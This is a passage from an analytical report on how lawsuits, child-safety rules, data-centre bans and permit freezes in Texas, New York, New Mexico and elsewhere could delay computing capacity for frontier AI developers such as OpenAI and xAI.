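Jury damages are the most plausible way for these rules to have a bigger effect. California, where families have brought many of the private suits, does not cap damages in ordinary injury cases, and juries can add punitive damages if a company consciously ignored a danger. If all 80 or so suits against OpenAI won $100 million each, which would be extraordinary, the $8 billion total would equal about ten weeks of its revenue. The number of claims could also grow. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only a tiny fraction would have a claim, but a thousand successful claims at $10 million each would cost $10 billion, or about three months of revenue.

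Meta has already reached a settlement of that size. In August 2026 it agreed to pay a total of $18 billion to nearly all the states and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune. (Chat GPT Is Eating the World gives the total as $16.7 billion.) $18 billion is about seven weeks of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, but it would be more than five months of revenue for OpenAI, whose losses already exceed its revenue.

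Chat GPT Is Eating the World concludes that any lawyer looking at OpenAI's cases would have to consider bankruptcy. It compares OpenAI to Johnson & Johnson, which put a subsidiary into bankruptcy to deal with thousands of claims over its baby powder. Bankruptcy would not necessarily stop OpenAI's research, because American companies can keep operating while they reorganise their debts, as Character.AI has done. The process also suspends most private lawsuits. But OpenAI would struggle to raise money for new computing capacity, which could delay its next models considerably. Its chips and researchers would still be valuable to others.

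OpenAI's rivals are also less vulnerable to large damages. Anthropic does not allow minors to use its chatbot and earns most of its revenue from business use, while Google can pay from its advertising income. Damages large enough to cripple OpenAI might therefore affect which company leads more than when the next advance comes.

Insurers could add to the pressure. In late 2025 several of them asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is less than three days of its current revenue, so losing it would make little difference to the company. But a hospital or bank may decide not to use AI if its insurer won't cover the technology's mistakes, and enough such decisions would reduce the sales that pay for the next model. So far there is little public evidence of customers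 leaving for this reason.

Some child-safety proposals would make general-purpose chatbots impossible to sell to minors. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. A developer cannot honestly promise that a model that will discuss almost anything is incapable of such harms. Newsom warned that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using these chatbots.

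Developers would lose many users under such a ban, since nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites. They would lose much less revenue. Many teenagers use free versions, which take up chips but bring in no subscriptions, so a developer could even have more computing capacity left for research. Universal age checks would hurt developers more if adults stopped using a chatbot rather than show an identity document. Even then, companies could still sell to businesses and programmers, who seldom need to prove that they are over 18.

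Lawsuits might also lead developers to test finished models for longer before release. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, also alleges that the company put speed to market ahead of users' safety, according to the radio station KIOA. If juries punished such haste, a developer might test each model for three months longer. That would postpone every release, but it would slow development itself only if the tests used scarce chips and staff or if lost sales reduced the development budget.

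## How much computing capacity have data-centre bans held up?

Bans on building data centres directly affect computing capacity, which rules on chatbots seldom do. By October 2026 the United States had more than 300 local bans. They seemed likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of data centres, while builders were on course to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. Texas could delay more capacity than all the local bans together. Its environmental regulator stopped approving data-centre permits for eight weeks in the autumn, and the next governor has promised a new moratorium. If that lasted until late 2028, it could delay more than 10 gigawatts.

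The industry measures a data centre by how much electricity it can draw. One gigawatt could supply about a million homes, and is about half the data-centre capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### The approvals a data centre needs

A large data centre needs several approvals, usually from different officials. The city or county must have zoned the land for data centres, or agree to rezone it. Before clearing and levelling a big site, the builder needs a stormwater permit, which covers the rain that runs off it. An air permit covers exhaust from diesel backup generators and any gas-fired power plant. Some projects also need permission to draw or discharge water. The grid operator or local utility must approve the connection. In Texas, one state agency issues both the air and stormwater permits, as Foxhall explains in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (2026).

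None of these approvals can replace another. A builder with zoned land, a power contract and a customer still can't level the ground without a stormwater permit, but one that already has the permit can usually keep working during a freeze. The effect of a freeze therefore depends on which approvals each project still lacks when the freeze begins.

Ordinary permit reviews can stop a project even without a moratorium. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of Project Jupiter in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme. Its developers planned to burn gas on the site and applied for two air permits, each for just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the two plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After more than 7,000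 public comments, the state postponed its decision by three months.

In April 2026 Oracle, which will run the campus, dropped the turbines and applied to use cleaner fuel cells. The fuel cells also needed gas, but New Mexico's State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

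### Why the counts disagree

The most widely repeated figure comes from *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. In the first three months of the year, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion. That is close to the $156 billion that The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

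The $130 billion total combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed, so it doesn't measure lost capacity. It is also hard to convert into gigawatts. At nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, it would buy a little over 3 gigawatts, but it would cover considerably more if developers left chips out of their announced prices.

Another claim, that half of all planned data centres would be delayed, started as a more careful estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity announced for 2026 worldwide. Since a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, as many as half of the year's projects could be late. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition, and it had recorded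 only nine cancellations. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reported that half of all planned American projects "have been delayed", presenting possible delays with several causes as delays that opponents had already caused.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the original estimate was too high. They report that Sightline found only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 under construction, while the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They rely on local filings and satellite images of each site. They argue that most of the projects Sightline marked as late were never realistic. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus and promised 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no progress.

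SemiAnalysis sells the *Datacenter Industry Model*, a database of more than 5,000 data centres. It has also audited projects in areas with local restrictions, one at a time, to see which ones a restriction would hold up. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, by Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) of SemiAnalysis, gives the firm's September estimate that 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20 faced a delay. By October the figure was 2.3 gigawatts out of about 21, all of it in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October figure leaves out the Texas permit freeze, by far the largest restriction in force at the time.

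| Count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | Value of US projects that opponents blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Sightline Climate, in Axios | Capacity due worldwide in 2026 with no sign of construction, whatever the reason | Up to 11 gigawatts |
| September audit, in Barkin and colleagues | Capacity facing delay, among projects under local restrictions | 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts |
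| October audit, in Tom's Hardware | The same, without the Texas permit freeze | 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts |

All these organisations have something to sell. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, and charges for its detailed reports, which look more valuable when opposition is growing. SemiAnalysis sells to cloud companies, chip makers and investors, many of whom would like to hear that the boom is safe. These customers would also lose money on a bad forecast, so the firm has a reason to be accurate. But it keeps much of its site-by-site data for customers, and outsiders can't easily check its judgement about which projects will be delayed.

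Other evidence supports the audits' findings. American data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the consultancy Rystad Energy expects pauses to delay only about 1 gigawatt nationwide if Texas does not impose another pause. Slow construction causes far more delay, pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

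The audits measure how much capacity bans will delay, which is what matters most here, but they are worse at counting projects that are abandoned early. If a town refuses to rezone a field in 2026, a data centre that might have opened there in 2029 never enters the forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that developers have proposed far more projects than anyone will build, with requests for over a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of grid connections nationwide. With so many spare proposals, a few dozen refusals hardly matter, though they would matter more if refusals became common in places with available power.

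### Why most projects escaped

Many bans cover places where nobody was about to build much. By April 2026, the Indiana counties of Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White had halted new projects. None had a data centre, and Knuhtsen and colleagues knew only of early-stage plans there. A moratorium is easy to pass in a county with no large project to lose, and the county may act because residents have read about such a project elsewhere.

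In other places, the project already has the approval that the ban withholds, or doesn't need it. Moratoria usually stop new applications and leave existing permits alone. Rystad Energy estimates that about half of the American capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on, and that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs an approval.

Other projects avoid delay because the pause ends before they are ready to build. Tulsa's city council, for instance, paused data-centre construction until the end of 2026, which does not delay a company that would not have been ready to build there before 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data centre, and builders spend much of that time waiting for equipment or a grid connection. A one-year pause on zoning may therefore end while the builder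 would have been waiting anyway. An economist quoted in EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* said that a moratorium looks the same to a developer as a decade-long connection queue.

This also makes it hard to tell how much delay a ban has caused. If a site has to wait until 2029 for power, a moratorium that ends in 2027 adds no delay, but a count of projects held up by opponents can still include it.

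### Texas stops and restarts

Texas has more planned capacity than any other state, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, used to promote it as a centre of AI development. By the autumn of 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of large new users to its main grid, more than five times the grid's record demand. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of this demand would never arrive, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Some developers had filed the same project in several parts of the state.

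On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was to collect information on each project's owners, finances, water use and effect on its neighbours. Companies that refused to answer could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). ERCOT would approve no new data-centre connections until the audit was complete. It aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

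The research firm BloombergNEF estimated early on that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). But *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by Life:Powered, an advocacy group that favours data centres, cites a Cushman & Wakefield count of about 3.4 gigawatts operating in Texas, 4.7 under construction and nearly 29 planned, or about 37 in total. BloombergNEF's figure therefore probably includes many requests that would not have led to a building any time soon.

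The August order stopped only grid connections, so builders could still generate their own electricity. On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt all permits for data centres. Projects with their own gas turbines then also had to wait, because they could not get an air permit.

The regulator continued some permitting work after Abbott's pause. The watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions for data centres in the weeks that followed, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. Officials had approved stormwater coverage for 11 permits, certified emissions estimates for seven, issued public notices for three, and assigned engineers to 14 others or fast-tracked them. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing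 them, and that "no permits have been approved". The regulator then said it had suspended the stormwater permits. It also shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. She had called his measures an "election year stunt" and promised a moratorium of her own, according to Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*. On 13 November Abbott's office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. By 17 November the regulator was reviewing permits as normal, though ERCOT's report was not due until 10 December. Public Citizen called on the regulator's commissioners to resign.

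The first known permit after the restart was an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre at Starbase, in south Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI business, so a frontier developer was among the first to benefit.

The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. Barkin and colleagues had predicted that some projects could fit an interruption of about that length into their schedules, and there is no public sign that it delayed a frontier model. The pause on grid connections lasted longer. Rystad Energy described it as still in force in late November. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects in the audit had replied to ERCOT by 3 December, and ERCOT still planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the utility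 commission a week later. Only six of more than 400 projects had signalled they were willing to make their answers public.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and wants to stop approvals until the legislature passes new protections for residents. The regular session ends on 31 May, and new rules would probably take effect around September. Republicans still hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so she will need a deal with them to pass her laws. Abbott's late restart may have made her less willing to compromise with the industry. The investment bank TD Cowen expects the restart to increase pressure on her to take a firm stand, CNA reported.

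Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause lasting until September would delay about 3 gigawatts. Builders could cut that to as little as 1.5 gigawatts by applying for stormwater permits before Hinojosa takes office and clearing their land early. If the pauses continued for another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts. The country would then have about 170 gigawatts installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a shortfall of 4%. Most of the missing capacity would open by the end of 2030.

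Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research gives a higher estimate than Rystad, saying that Hinojosa's victory immediately exposes roughly 13 gigawatts of capacity in Texas to a pause. He expects projects with power but no environmental permit to slip by 12 to 18 months, and those with "power, permits and steel" to carry on. His estimate is probably higher partly because not all exposed capacity will be late. Rystad also starts from a forecast that leaves out projects it considers unlikely.

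### New York, Oregon, Maine and Loudoun County

New York's moratorium was the first to cover a whole state. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered it on 14 July 2026 for up to a year, while officials study how large data centres affect the environment. It applies to proposed sites able to draw at least 50 megawatts, which includes any data centre big enough for a frontier training run. But it exempts projects whose applications for certain state permits were already complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*), so the projects furthest along can continue.

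Oregon first froze the use of state land, then on 9 October extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits. The freeze will last until 1 July 2027. Like the Texas freeze, it can stop a project on private land that a county has already zoned for data centres.

Maine nearly imposed a ban before either of them. Its legislature passed a bill to halt data centres above 20 megawatts until October 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April. The veto made little difference to compute, because Maine had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

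Resistance in Loudoun County, Virginia, is more surprising, since property tax on its roughly 233 data-centre buildings funds about 39% of the county's budget. In September the county board voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A month later Amazon dropped plans for four data-centre buildings on a former university campus it had bought for $427 million. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which cites the Washington Post, reports that Amazon promised never to build data centres there. Amazon will use most of the land for homes and other development, and give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. It had believed the existing zoning allowed data centres, but it settled rather than go to court.

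The land cost Amazon about 0.2% of what it planned to invest in 2026, so the company can easily bear the loss.

### Which years are exposed

New bans can have little effect on data centres due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 gigawatts to open that year in the 20 states with the most construction. About three-quarters of that is already being built, which leaves roughly 8 gigawatts not yet started. According to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), 40 campuses worldwide with more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027 are at an advanced stage, and most are more than half finished.

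When SemiAnalysis was predicting that 43 gigawatts would open in 2027, the investor Brad Gerstner expected about 25. If he is right, the gap is much more likely to be due to shortages of electricians, equipment and power than to local bans, because the buildings in the forecast already have their permits.

More of the capacity due in 2028 is at risk. Barkin and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and construction has not started on most of it. Builders still need many of the approvals and will have to seek them under officials elected in November 2026.

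Those voters approved nearly every local moratorium on the ballot, The National reports. Data Center Watch counted 12 supporters of bans or moratoria among the 34 winning candidates for governor (Associated Press, *AI Data Centers Took a Beating*, 2026). Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause (*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, including 88.4 in Texas.

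Planned capacity is a poor guide to what will be built. Rystad Energy expects builders to complete 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030, or about two-fifths. If builders completed the same share in Cleanview's nine states, a pause there could affect around 64 gigawatts over several years.

Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated how much of the capacity due to be added in 2028 would be in states whose governor favoured a pause. The total would be about 30 gigawatts if every pro-pause candidate won, and 5.7 gigawatts, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both sides had backed a pause, if the less restrictive candidate won everywhere. Hinojosa's victory in Texas adds about 18 gigawatts, close to 30% of the national total, to the 5.7. The true figure is therefore probably between 24 and 30 gigawatts, or 40–50% of what the country is due to add in 2028.

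Only part of that capacity will be delayed. Most of the candidates promised a pause until new rules are ready, not a permanent ban. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, would lift her pause for data centres that use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new construction, and Democrats have also won a majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the state's largest utility serves data centres. A company that can meet such conditions will accept the added cost, as it would a fine, and build.

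The conditions may last longer than the pauses. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require data centres to commit to 14 years of service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Amazon or Google could meet these terms without much trouble, but a speculative developer with no customer probably couldn't. Rystad Energy had already left most such projects out of its forecast, so the rule may remove them from the queue without removing much capacity that frontier developers would have used.

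A long freeze in Texas might also reduce developers' computing capacity by less than these totals suggest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that chips and memory may become a tighter limit than data centres in 2027 and 2028, in which case some of the delayed data centres would have stood partly empty anyway.

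## Can developers bring their own power or build somewhere else?

Developers can get round many energy and siting limits by paying more, and they usually will, because electricity costs little compared with chips. xAI, for example, brought one of the world's largest AI data centres into operation with gas turbines that had no air permit. But paying more helps less when the alternative power source or site also needs approval. In New Mexico, for instance, Oracle and its partners have put up buildings for OpenAI that still have no power.

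### Why developers will overpay for electricity

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of xAI's second Memphis data centre at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $38 billion a gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $7.6 billion a year for each gigawatt. A gigawatt of equipment running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. The table uses an assumed normal price of $60 per megawatt-hour and leaves out cooling and staff.

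| Electricity price | Power for a year | Power, chips and buildings for a year | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.5 billion | $8.1 billion | – |
| Twice normal | $1.1 billion | $8.7 billion | 6% |
| Four times normal | $2.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 19% |
| Ten times normal | $5.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 58% |

Paying four times the normal price for power for a year would cost an extra $1.6 billion, about as much as the owner would lose by leaving a finished data centre idle for eleven weeks. Customers also pay far more for computing than the electricity costs. Anthropic has a contract to pay xAI (now SpaceXAI) $1.25 billion a month, according to Cleanview. Even if that bought a full gigawatt, the rent would be nearly 30 times the normal power bill.

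### Getting power sooner

Getting a grid connection takes five to seven years in some regions, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*. The usual alternative is to generate electricity at the data centre, mostly from gas. Rented turbines on trailers can arrive within months, but there are not enough for everyone. xAI alone accounts for 67% of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine supplier, by Cleanview's count. Buyers of some large turbines may wait more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

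Batteries don't generate power, but they can smooth sudden jumps in a data centre's demand and supply it during a short peak. xAI bought $430 million of Tesla batteries in 2025, about 1% of what Colossus 2 cost.

A developer can also agree to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown for a data centre. The study did not examine whether local power lines could carry the load, so some sites would still have to wait for new lines.

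Paying for the missing equipment can also save time. According to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*, xAI built two substations at Colossus 1 for $24 million each and finished the work in 97 days, when the utility would have taken 12 to 18 months. Some states now require such payments. In July 2026 Virginia's utility regulator ordered Dominion Energy to make large customers contribute to the lines and substations built for them.

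Credits on household bills would be cheap too. Giving 100,000 households $20 a month would cost $24 million a year, less than 0.1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. That might satisfy people worried about their bills, but it wouldn't reduce noise or exhaust fumes.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 mobile gas generators arrived at a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI was turning into its first large data centre, Colossus 1. The first chips were running by September. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives the construction time as 122 days. xAI ran up to 35 turbines there without permits, according to the civil-rights organisation NAACP. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15.

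Memphis residents objected, so xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in another state. In mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre. Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit, SemiAnalysis reported, because it considered turbines on trailers mobile. Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow.

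xAI started with 18 turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by the following June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Drone footage showed unpermitted turbines still operating nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP.

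Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for xAI on 10 March 2026, a week after a company official discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). Together they can generate 1.2 gigawatts. The temporary turbines still had no permit, and the NAACP sued over them in April. In its complaint, the NAACP estimates that the 27 then on site could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the 250 tons at which Project Jupiter's original gas plants would have faced stricter rules.

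In July the company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, said it had agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines it had by then. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*, reports that it had a year to finish. The permanent turbines were then delayed, and the regulator let some of the temporary ones operate for five more months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

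On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit and held that the turbines are not mobile sources. The Mississippi regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

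The company also faces penalties for starting construction in Southaven without stormwater permits. It told investors the penalties could reach $6.1 million, which is less than Anthropic pays the company every four hours.

There is no public sign that any of this has reduced the computing available at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to grow from 946 to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. The NAACP has asked Judge Brown for a preliminary injunction, which would apply before the trial, but she had not ruled by the end of October. If she stopped the temporary turbines before enough permanent ones were running, xAI might have to switch off part of the data centre. But by then the unpermitted turbines would have powered it for more than a year.

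### The blocked pipeline at Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter had strong political support at first. New Mexico's governor signed a memorandum with one of its developers in February 2025, and Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in bonds that September, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney's legal threats* (2026). The project replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. The fuel cells depended on a 17-mile pipeline.

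About 0.6 miles of the pipeline's route crossed state trust land, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Are ORCL, BE Stocks Falling Today?*. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's land commissioner, refused permission in March 2026 and again in July. She called the burden on water and other natural resources "extreme", Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*. The pipeline company, Energy Transfer, then postponed the pipeline's opening from 15 August to 1 February 2027, according to Stan's (2026) *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. The pipeline was originally expected to cost $60 million, about 0.04% of the investment planned for the campus.

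Oracle publicly insisted the project was on schedule. But in September it sent one of the developers a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events outside its control may prevent a contract from being carried out. In October it was considering trucking in compressed gas, as it had done for more than a year at a data centre near Salt Lake City. Freedom Bunker's *From Force Majeure To Forced Haulage* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the cost at about four times the price of gas at a major pipeline hub.

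Oracle could afford that, but would struggle to find enough trucks. One large trailer would supply 100 megawatts for about 40 minutes, so the 1,600 megawatts the campus now plans to use would need nearly 580 trailers a day, or one every two and a half minutes. Trucks might supply an early phase, but not the whole site.

Trucked gas would not remove the need for an air permit either. In October the developers redesigned the fuel-cell plant to cut emissions by about 35%. The state's lawyers responded that the application was "not ready for primetime", according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells, had estimated emissions by testing one 65-kilowatt cell and multiplying the result by 37,800. Opponents argue that this method could greatly magnify a small measurement error.

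The developers gave up their right to a decision by 23 November rather than risk a refusal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. They and the state also asked to cancel a public hearing planned for 7 December. The decision will probably fall to the administration of governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data-centre development on her first day in office.

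The campus would give OpenAI almost as much capacity as the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. This is the clearest case so far of a present-harm rule keeping computing capacity from a frontier developer, though the rule limits one site and OpenAI has others.

### Other states and smaller sites

xAI moved its power plant about a mile to reach a friendlier regulator. Few developers can do that, and starting again on new land can take more than four years. A large company is more likely to send its chips to another data centre it is already building. That becomes harder as opposition spreads. The share of Americans who oppose data-centre construction in their area rose from 42% to 71% in a year, according to a survey cited by Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*.

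Developers can also split a training run between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different examples, and the sites regularly share the resulting updates to the model over fibre-optic cables. Google trained its original Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Epoch AI judged in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a 10-gigawatt run spread over about two dozen sites would be feasible. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because much of the work is generating separate attempts at a task.

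Morgan Stanley recommends smaller projects because it finds that opposition grows faster than a project's size. But each site in Epoch AI's example would draw over 400 megawatts, more than eight times the 50-megawatt threshold for New York's halt. To reach one gigawatt with sites below that threshold, a developer would need more than 20 of them, each with its own approvals and neighbours.

### Building abroad

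The largest foreign project for an American developer is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Its backers announced it in May 2025 and promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. Abu Dhabi offers land, gas and a government that wants the project, but the US requires a licence to export advanced AI chips there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for G42, the Emirati company building the site. That many chips would use about 65 megawatts, based on the power needs of a planned SpaceXAI expansion described in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026), so the full gigawatt would need around 15 times as many.

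War is another risk in the Gulf. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drone attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

Chips for most of western Europe don't need such a licence. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt project in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap. Google plans a much larger site in India, where it promised in October 2025 to invest $15 billion over five years. But developers can face local opposition abroad too. Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

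Foreign sites add capacity over several years, so they are a poor replacement for an American data centre that was due to open next spring, unless they are already nearly finished.

### Can national governments overrule local refusals?

The US government has tried to help developers, but it has not taken over local planning. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres and offered federal land for them. Data centres on federal land can avoid county zoning, but they still need air permits, which states usually issue. In December he asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but told them to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms.

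The Justice Department went further in Southaven, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and asking Judge Brown to dismiss the NAACP's suit. In October she let the government join the case but ruled that the government could not end it. Congress had deliberately allowed people to sue when governments chose not to enforce the Clean Air Act.

Federal power is stronger over pipelines that cross state lines. A company with a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can take the land it needs, and the Supreme Court held in *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021) that this includes state land. Energy Transfer instead changed its route to avoid the trust land. In October 2026 FERC proposed making gas pipelines easier to approve, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*.

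New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is contesting FERC's review of the Jupiter pipeline because it leaves out emissions from the data centre the pipeline would supply, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). He may struggle to win, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that agencies need not study the environmental effects of separate projects. Even if he loses, federal approval would cover only the gas supply, and the data centre would still need an air permit from New Mexico.

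Britain's government can intervene more directly. Ministers have approved several data centres that local councils had refused, although in January 2026 they conceded a legal error in approving one at Iver, west of London.

### Is money still enough?

Morgan Stanley wrote in August 2026 that "capital alone no longer clears a site." It thinks the limit comes from many local decisions that federal policy cannot reach, and it doesn't expect a nationwide moratorium. The bank also forecasts that American data centres will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting on-site generation and other ways to get power sooner.

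The bank separates complaints a developer can fix, such as water use, from "societal objections" that no design change will satisfy. Garcia Richard's refusal was partly a societal objection. She opposed more greenhouse gases as well as the use of state land, and an offer of $50 million for the county's water system did not change her mind.

Morgan Stanley is right that money may not be enough at a particular site, but this is weaker evidence that it isn't enough for a whole company. The remedies it recommends include gas turbines, fuel cells, sites beside nuclear plants and former Bitcoin mines, all of which a rich developer can buy. The richest companies can also pursue a dozen sites and finish the ones that get approval. Limits would constrain these companies only if refusals spread to most places with available power, or if turbines and other equipment ran out. Both are more likely for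 2028 than for 2027.

### Would Chinese developers gain?

Critics of data-centre limits often warn that China would take the lead. China's government can build where it wants with little local resistance, as Lichtenberg notes, and the country adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States. But power has not been the main obstacle for Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

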